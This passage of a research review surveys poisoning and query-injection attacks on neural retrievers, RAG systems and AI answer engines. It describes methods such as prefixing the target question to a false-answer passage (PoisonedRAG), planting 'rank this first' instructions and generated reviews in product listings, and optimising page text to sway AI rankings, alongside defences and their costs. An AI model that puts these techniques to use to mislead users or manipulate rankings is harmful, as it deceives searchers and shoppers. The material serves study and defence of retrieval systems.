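In this formula, $s$ is similarity, $p_i$ is the relevant passage for query $q_i$, $x_j$ is a relevant passage with an off-topic sentence, and $y_j$ is an irrelevant passage with a query or keywords added. The temperatures $\tau$ and $\tau'$ control how strongly differences in similarity count. Tamber used 0.01 for $\tau$ and tried 0.01 and 0.011 for $\tau'$. Raising $\tau'$ from 0.01 to 0.011 makes the term for an altered passage with a similarity of 0.8 about 1,400 times smaller, so training pushes that passage away less strongly.

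The table shows the results with $\tau'=0.01$ and varied sentences. Tamber also fine-tuned a version without altered passages, to separate the drawbacks of the defence from the effect of further training. The last two columns give top-5 success before and after the defence, averaged over different positions and numbers of copies or sentences.

| Collection | nDCG@10: original / ordinary training / with defence | Query injection, top-5 | Off-topic sentences, top-5 |
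|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 | 0.702 / 0.709 / 0.709 | 19.3% → 0.1% | 36.5% → 2.4% |
| TREC 2020 | 0.677 / 0.692 / 0.679 | 18.2% → 0.1% | 41.2% → 3.1% |
| Climate-FEVER | 0.312 / 0.236 / 0.169 | 72.3% → 9.0% | 79.1% → 4.1% |
| FiQA | 0.406 / 0.396 / 0.258 | 56.9% → 2.4% | 66.7% → 3.6% |
| NFCorpus | 0.373 / 0.372 / 0.328 | 47.2% → 8.7% | 86.9% → 18.3% |
| SciFact | 0.741 / 0.746 / 0.638 | 80.3% → 12.1% | 94.8% → 15.1% |
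| TREC-COVID | 0.781 / 0.753 / 0.696 | 47.5% → 0.4% | 28.1% → 3.3% |

On the TREC Deep Learning queries, which use the same collection as the training data, the defence barely reduced ranking quality. On FiQA, ordinary training lowered nDCG@10 only slightly, but adding the altered passages lowered it by about a third. On Climate-FEVER, roughly half of the loss came from ordinary training. An operator who tested the defended model only on MS MARCO would not see these losses.

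The milder setting of $\tau'$ recovered some of the lost quality. On FiQA, nDCG@10 rose from 0.258 to 0.308, but top-5 success for query injection also rose, from 2.4% to 14.9%. Training on hateful sentences instead of varied ones preserved more quality on most of the other collections, but the resulting model kept random sentences in the top five more often (30.4% on SciFact, compared with 15.1%).

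The loss treats a good passage with one unrelated sentence as a wrong answer, just like a random passage with a copied query. This penalty is harsh because the good passage still answers the question, and many legitimate documents digress. It may explain much of the damage on other collections, but Tamber did not test this by training separate versions against query injection and off-topic sentences. A fall in top-5 success for off-topic sentences does not always help searchers, who may lose a useful answer along with the advertisement.

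More recent work on robust training mostly concerns other kinds of error. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a 2026 survey, describes two main approaches. The first, hard negative training, teaches a retriever to distinguish relevant documents from plausible but misleading ones. The survey cites recent evidence that carefully chosen examples improve robustness under attack. Tamber's altered passages are a very specific kind of hard negative. The second approach trains on typos and misspellings, which is unlikely to help against an injected query that is spelled correctly.

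### Combining BM25 with a neural ranker

Parry and colleagues suggest that older search pipelines, which combined word matching with other features, would withstand attacks that exploit the weaknesses of neural models. This is plausible for off-topic text, which BM25 penalises, but much less so for query injection, which also raises BM25 scores.

Sung and colleagues tested a hybrid retriever that pairs BM25 with latent semantic analysis. Latent semantic analysis is not a neural model, so the results are only indirect evidence about neural search. The retriever merges the two rankings with reciprocal rank fusion, which adds $1/(60+r)$ to a document's score for each list in which it has rank $r$. On SciFact, the hybrid and both of its parts had 100% exposure. On NFCorpus, the hybrid's exposure was 91.0%, compared with 87.6% for BM25 alone and 82.4% for latent semantic analysis alone.

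The formula helps explain why a second ranker may not stop an attack. A document that ranks first in one list and is missing from the other scores 1/61, the same as a document that ranks 62nd in both. If few genuine documents rank well in both lists, an attack that works on only one ranker can still succeed.

A stricter rule could require a document to rank well under both methods. This should stop many passages like the goldfish one, because most dual encoders rarely promoted passages containing a single copied query on the TREC queries. But it would also exclude good passages that use different words from the query, and finding those is one of the main reasons to use a neural retriever.

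### Information outside the passage

These defences all use the passage's text, sometimes with the query or the other results. A web search engine can also use the signals that helped against older spam, such as links and a site's history. If a site suddenly adds common questions to hundreds of unrelated pages, the pattern may be obvious even though each page looks harmless.

A page's history could be especially useful against off-topic injection. Comparing the page with its previous version would isolate the new sentence, so a classifier would not have to find it among the others. Honest owners edit their pages too, so a change would only be a reason to check further. A newly planted page has no earlier version to compare. An advertisement added to a respected site also benefits from that site's links and reputation. A private collection of documents for RAG may have no links, but its operator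 might know who added each document and when.

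## Evidence from complete retrieval systems and live search

An injected document can rank well in a test of one model and still fail at another stage of the system. Tests of whole systems show that a copied query helps mainly at the first stage, retrieval, and loses much of its advantage when legitimate passages contain the same query. Evidence from live search is much more limited.

### Why PoisonedRAG copies the question

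In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) attacked RAG systems by planting short texts that support a wrong answer. The attacker picks a question, such as who runs OpenAI, and wants the system to reply with a false name. The attacker can add five texts per question to the collection but can't read the rest of it or use the system's language model. In the main version, the attacker can't use the retriever either.

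A planted text has to meet two conditions. The retriever must fetch it for the question, and the language model must give the wrong answer after reading it. These conditions can conflict. A text that consists only of the question is almost certain to be fetched, but it contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore join two parts:

$$P = Q \oplus I$$

Here $Q$ is the exact question, and $I$ is a passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that supports the wrong answer. The attack uses the question as the first part because no other text is more similar to the question, and because it doesn't interfere with the passage that follows.

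They also tested each part alone, which shows how much the copied question contributes. The first figure in each cell is the share of planted texts that the retriever placed in its top five, and the second is the share of questions that received the attacker's answer. The system passed five texts to the language model, so a first figure of 100% means planted texts filled all five places.

| Collection | Question alone | Passage alone | Question and passage |
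|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 100% / 3% | 48% / 69% | 96% / 97% |
| HotpotQA | 100% / 6% | 99% / 100% | 100% / 99% |
| MS MARCO | 100% / 2% | 36% / 57% | 89% / 91% |

Copying the question into the planted texts at least doubled the share that reached the language model on Natural Questions and MS MARCO. It made almost no difference on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one text, because the planted texts already ranked well without it. HotpotQA questions may contain enough distinctive names that any text written about them matches closely, but Zou and colleagues did not test this.

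Unlike the goldfish passage, these passages were on the right subject before anyone added the query, because GPT-4 wrote them about the question. The experiment is therefore closer to Tamber's test on fifth-ranked passages than to the tests on random text. In Tamber's test, one copy of the query was often enough to move a passage to first place.

Copying the question worked nearly as well as using full access to the retriever and its gradients to optimise the first part of the planted text. The retriever placed 89% to 100% of the planted texts in the top five when they began with the copied question, and 94% to 100% when they began with the optimised text. Putting the question after the passage instead of before it made little difference, with 86% to 100% reaching the top five. The passages were so short that the question made up a large part of the text in either position.

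An attacker who guesses the question slightly wrong loses some of this advantage. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each question five times and searched with the new versions, while the planted texts kept the old wording. The share of planted texts in the top five fell from 96% to 83% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 70% on MS MARCO, and stayed at 100% on HotpotQA. Exact wording therefore helps, but a dual encoder also matches a question to its paraphrases.

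The study tested three retrievers, all dual encoders, so it did not compare them with BM25. Sung and colleagues found BM25 equally vulnerable to copied queries on SciFact.

### Competing passages with the same question

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that attacks such as PoisonedRAG work only when the retrieved texts include more planted texts than correct ones. Attackers can easily do this in many test collections. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found that for most Natural Questions queries, only one retrieved text contained the correct answer, which left four places for the attacker.

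Zhang and colleagues then added correct passages to five collections, first 5 and then 30 for each target question. For the main version of PoisonedRAG, the table again lists the share of planted texts in the top five, followed by the share of questions that received the attacker's answer. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions, and SQuAD contains questions that paid workers wrote about Wikipedia articles.

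| Collection | Original | 5 correct passages added | 30 correct passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 96% / 62% | 48% / 11% | 19% / 3% |
| HotpotQA | 100% / 81% | 50% / 20% | 18% / 5% |
| MS MARCO | 93% / 81% | 57% / 30% | 27% / 8% |
| BoolQ | 96% / 65% | 53% / 35% | 23% / 11% |
| SQuAD | 95% / 91% | 44% / 21% | 12% / 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding relevant content to a collection can protect it without any other defence. However, they had GPT-4o-mini write each added passage to support the correct answer, then put the target question in front of it, so the defence used query injection as well as the attack.

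The retrieval figures are close to what one would expect from this. If the retriever had no preference between planted and added passages, five planted texts competing with five others would take 50% of the places, and five competing with 30 would take 14%. The measured shares were 44% to 57% and 12% to 27%. The attacker's advantage at retrieval seems to have come largely from planting the only texts that contained the question. The benchmark did not include correct passages without the question, which might compete much less effectively.

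The result is still relevant to ordinary websites, since many legitimate pages use a common question as a heading. An attacker who targets such a question may compete with many pages that have the same wording, but is more likely to face none if the question is rare or about a new product.

When Zhang and colleagues added five correct passages in tests on Natural Questions, the planted texts' share of the top five results halved, while the share of wrong answers fell by more than four fifths. This fits the argument that the number of planted texts retrieved matters, although some wrong answers remained even when planted texts filled fewer than one of the top five places on average.

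The text after the copied question also matters more when other passages contain the question. PoisonedRAG follows the question with a passage that supports the wrong answer, while another attack follows it with an instruction to give that answer. On the original Natural Questions collection, the retriever placed 91% of the texts with instructions in the top five, almost as many as for PoisonedRAG. With five correct passages added, it placed 20% of them there, compared with 48% for PoisonedRAG. A copied question seems to rank higher next to text on the same subject than next to an instruction, just as unrelated text diluted short queries in the dual encoder that Sung and colleagues tested.

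Some systems also change the query before they search. Zhang and colleagues found that the attacks were less effective against a chatbot that rewrites each question using the earlier conversation. They attribute this to the rewriting, because the planted texts matched the original wording. Systems that retrieve only when the language model needs more information were also harder to attack, since some questions never triggered a search.

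### BM25 and dense retrieval in one pipeline

Yin and colleagues compared BM25 with a dual encoder, BGE-large, in the same pipeline. They used Amazon product listings and measured how often an altered product reached the final recommendations. Qwen3-8B, an open language model, reranked the products and wrote the recommendations.

Earlier studies usually gave the altered text directly to the language model. Yin and colleagues instead put it back in the collection and reran the whole search. In the main test, they altered the product ranked tenth after reranking. Because the retriever had already selected this product, "survival" means staying in the retriever's top ten after the change. The table lists survival first, then the share of altered products among the three final recommendations.

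| Text added to the product | BM25 | BGE-large |
|---|---|---|
| fixed instruction to rank it first | 50.5% / 12.0% | 68.0% / 17.5% |
| instruction refined by a language model (TAP) | 89.5% / 39.5% | 87.0% / 41.0% |
| generated review (CORE-review) | 89.5% / 46.5% | 95.0% / 47.0% |
| generated reasoning (CORE-reason) | 91.0% / 48.0% | 98.5% / 59.0% |
| optimised strings of tokens, average of three methods | 72.8% / 1.3% | 77.0% / 1.2% |

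About one in five altered products dropped out at retrieval. Products with the fixed instruction dropped out most often. That instruction has nothing to do with the product or the query, so it adds off-topic text to the end of a relevant document. Half of these products dropped out under BM25 and a third under BGE-large, which fits the earlier finding that BM25 penalises off-topic text more. But the two columns come from separate samples of 200 queries, so different queries may explain part of the gap.

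CORE-reason was the only attack that did better in the full pipeline than when Yin and colleagues gave the altered product directly to the later stages. Its template leads a language model to write text that repeats the shopper's query several times, which is a form of query injection. The retriever scored this text highly, which helped the attack, while retrieval weakened most of the others.

#### The paired comparison

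Yin and colleagues compared the retrievers query by query on the 55 queries that the two samples shared. They tested each of the seven attacks on products that had ranked sixth and tenth. When they combined the 14 comparisons, attacks tended to be more effective with BGE-large than with BM25 (one-sided p = 0.003). They attribute this almost entirely to CORE-reason. With that attack, the altered product ranked about 2.2 places higher with BGE-large than with BM25 and reached the recommending model about 20 percentage points more often. For most of the other attacks, neither measure differed significantly.

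This is the most direct evidence that copied queries work better against a neural retriever than against BM25 in a complete system, but it is weak. The p-values for CORE-reason's rank were 0.016 and 0.008, and neither is below the threshold of about 0.0036 that a standard correction for 14 comparisons would require. The combined p-value of 0.003 probably overstates the evidence, because the method of combining the tests normally assumes that they are independent, and these used the same 55 queries.

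The pairs have the same query but may have different products, because BM25 and BGE-large may rank different products tenth. CORE-reason also adds reasons to buy the product, and that text may raise the product's score under a dual encoder, as may the repeated query. A cleaner test would add only the query to the same products and search them with both retrievers.

#### Later stages

A document's place in the input list affected the reranker and the recommending model in opposite ways. Yin and colleagues moved the altered product from sixth to tenth place without changing its text. For the four attacks that didn't use gradients, the reranker then put the product in its top three 16 to 35 percentage points more often. When the recommending model received the list directly, it chose the product 2 to 14 points less often. An attacker whose document barely gets past the retriever may therefore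 benefit from its low place if the system has a reranker of this kind.

Ready-made filters for prompt injection missed nearly all of the CORE texts, which read like product copy. Yin and colleagues then trained a small filter on examples from 104 queries, and it detected all seven attacks well. But in a realistic mix of one altered product to nine clean ones, about 29% of its alarms were false. They trained and tested it on the same seven attacks, a limitation it shares with the other trained detectors, which did poorly on unfamiliar attacks.

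### Planted text that nobody wrote for retrieval

Chang, Bao and colleagues (*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, USENIX Security 2026) report that natural queries rarely retrieve planted prompt injections unless the attacker has optimised the text for retrieval. Many studies of prompt injection through documents assume that the system will retrieve the planted text.

The survival rate of more than 50% for Yin and colleagues' fixed instruction does not contradict this, because they attached the instruction to products that already ranked in the top ten for the query. An attacker who plants a new document does not start with that ranking.

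Chang and colleagues split the planted text much as PoisonedRAG does, into a short fragment that gets it retrieved and a second part that carries the instructions. An algorithm constructs the fragment using only ordinary paid access to the embedding model, the dual encoder that produces the vectors. This cost as little as $0.21 per target query for OpenAI's models, and retrieval was close to 100% across 11 benchmarks and eight models.

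An attacker can apply the same idea with less effort by copying the target question. When Zou and colleagues planted instructions that quoted the question, the retriever placed 73% of them in the top five on Natural Questions, 75% on MS MARCO and 99% on HotpotQA. Chang and colleagues' method may matter most when the attacker needs near-certain retrieval, or when competing documents also contain the question.

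### Keyword stuffing in answer engines

An answer engine is a search service that writes a reply with citations instead of listing pages. Rewriting a page to get answer engines to cite it is called generative engine optimisation, or GEO. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *GEO*, which tested nine ways of rewriting a page. One was keyword stuffing, in which a language model adds more of the query's keywords to the text.

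For each query, "GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" took the top five Google results, rewrote one of them and had GPT-3.5 write an answer from all five. It measured visibility mainly by the share of the answer's words in sentences that cited the rewritten page, with more weight for sentences near the start. Adding quotations, statistics and citations raised visibility by up to 40%. Keyword stuffing performed poorly, and on Perplexity, a commercial answer engine, it often did worse than leaving the page unchanged.

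This result is sometimes relevant to query injection, but only for the last stage of a search. The language model always received the rewritten page as one of five, so extra keywords could not help at the retrieval stage, where PoisonedRAG's copied question was most useful. The page also came from Google's first five results and was probably relevant already. The experiment suggests that adding keywords to a good page doesn't make a language model cite it more often. It does not show what would happen to the goldfish passage or to a page that Google had ranked fiftieth.

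Later benchmarks often have the same gap. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* that C-SEO Bench and E-GEO also give a language model the rewritten text alongside a fixed set of competitors, so they test which source the model selects but not whether a search would find it. SAGEO Arena instead puts the rewritten pages back into a crawled collection and follows them through retrieval, reranking and the final answer. According to Kong and colleagues, its results show that losses in earlier stages can erase gains in the final one. Yin and colleagues found the same for most of their attacks.

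### Rewritten pages on the live web

Kong and colleagues ran the test with real web pages and current commercial systems. They invented 80 brands in unusual categories and published six product pages for each on a working shop site. Each brand's six products had the same specifications and almost the same price. The researchers left one of the six pages unchanged and rewrote the other five, each with a different optimisation method. They then asked ChatGPT with GPT-6, Gemini 3.6 Thinking and Grok to rank the six products.

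CORE, the method behind two of the attacks that Yin and colleagues tested, came first for 66.3% to 76.3% of the brands, compared with about 17% expected by chance. The text of a live page can therefore strongly affect how these systems rank otherwise identical products.

None of the five methods was keyword stuffing. The test also left out retrieval, as the GEO study did, because Kong and colleagues gave the systems either the addresses of the six pages or the address of a brand page that linked to them.

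CORE also had an advantage over the other methods, because only CORE had a final phase in which its optimiser received ChatGPT's rankings of the products not yet in first place and revised their text. Three of the researchers had also helped to develop CORE. An independent comparison that gave every method the same feedback would be more convincing, though neither fact invalidates the result.

The advantage did not extend to every language model. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the same descriptions and reviews in plain text, it usually ranked CORE's product last, with an average rank of 5.56 out of 6, and most often ranked the original first. Even among the three search systems, any two ranked the same product first for only 49% to 66% of the brands.

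### Query injection outside experiments

None of these studies documents a case of abuse in which a site owner added common queries to text that doesn't answer them and a neural or AI search system then ranked or cited the page. Kong and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers changed the rankings of live answer engines by adding text to pages. Those experiments show that manipulation is possible, but they don't show that site owners are doing it with copied queries.

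Zou and colleagues also cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, which again measures opportunity, not actual attacks. Google's spam policies now cover AI responses but don't report how many pages violate them. None of this work measures how common query injection aimed at neural search is.

Claims about how well GEO works need care. The "up to 40%" in the original GEO study is not an estimate of extra visitors. A seller's before-and-after example would be even weaker evidence, because rankings can change for reasons unrelated to the text. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, reversing the order of the links given to ChatGPT raised the share of brands for which CORE came first from 73.8% to 93.8%, without any change to the pages.

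Researchers could in principle measure how common these attacks are by drawing a random sample of pages, as Ntoulas and colleagues did for older spam, and looking for common queries in text on other subjects. A search company could do this more easily than outsiders, since it knows what people type and which pages its systems retrieve. Separating attacks from ordinary headings and FAQs would be difficult, because a copied query looks the same in both.
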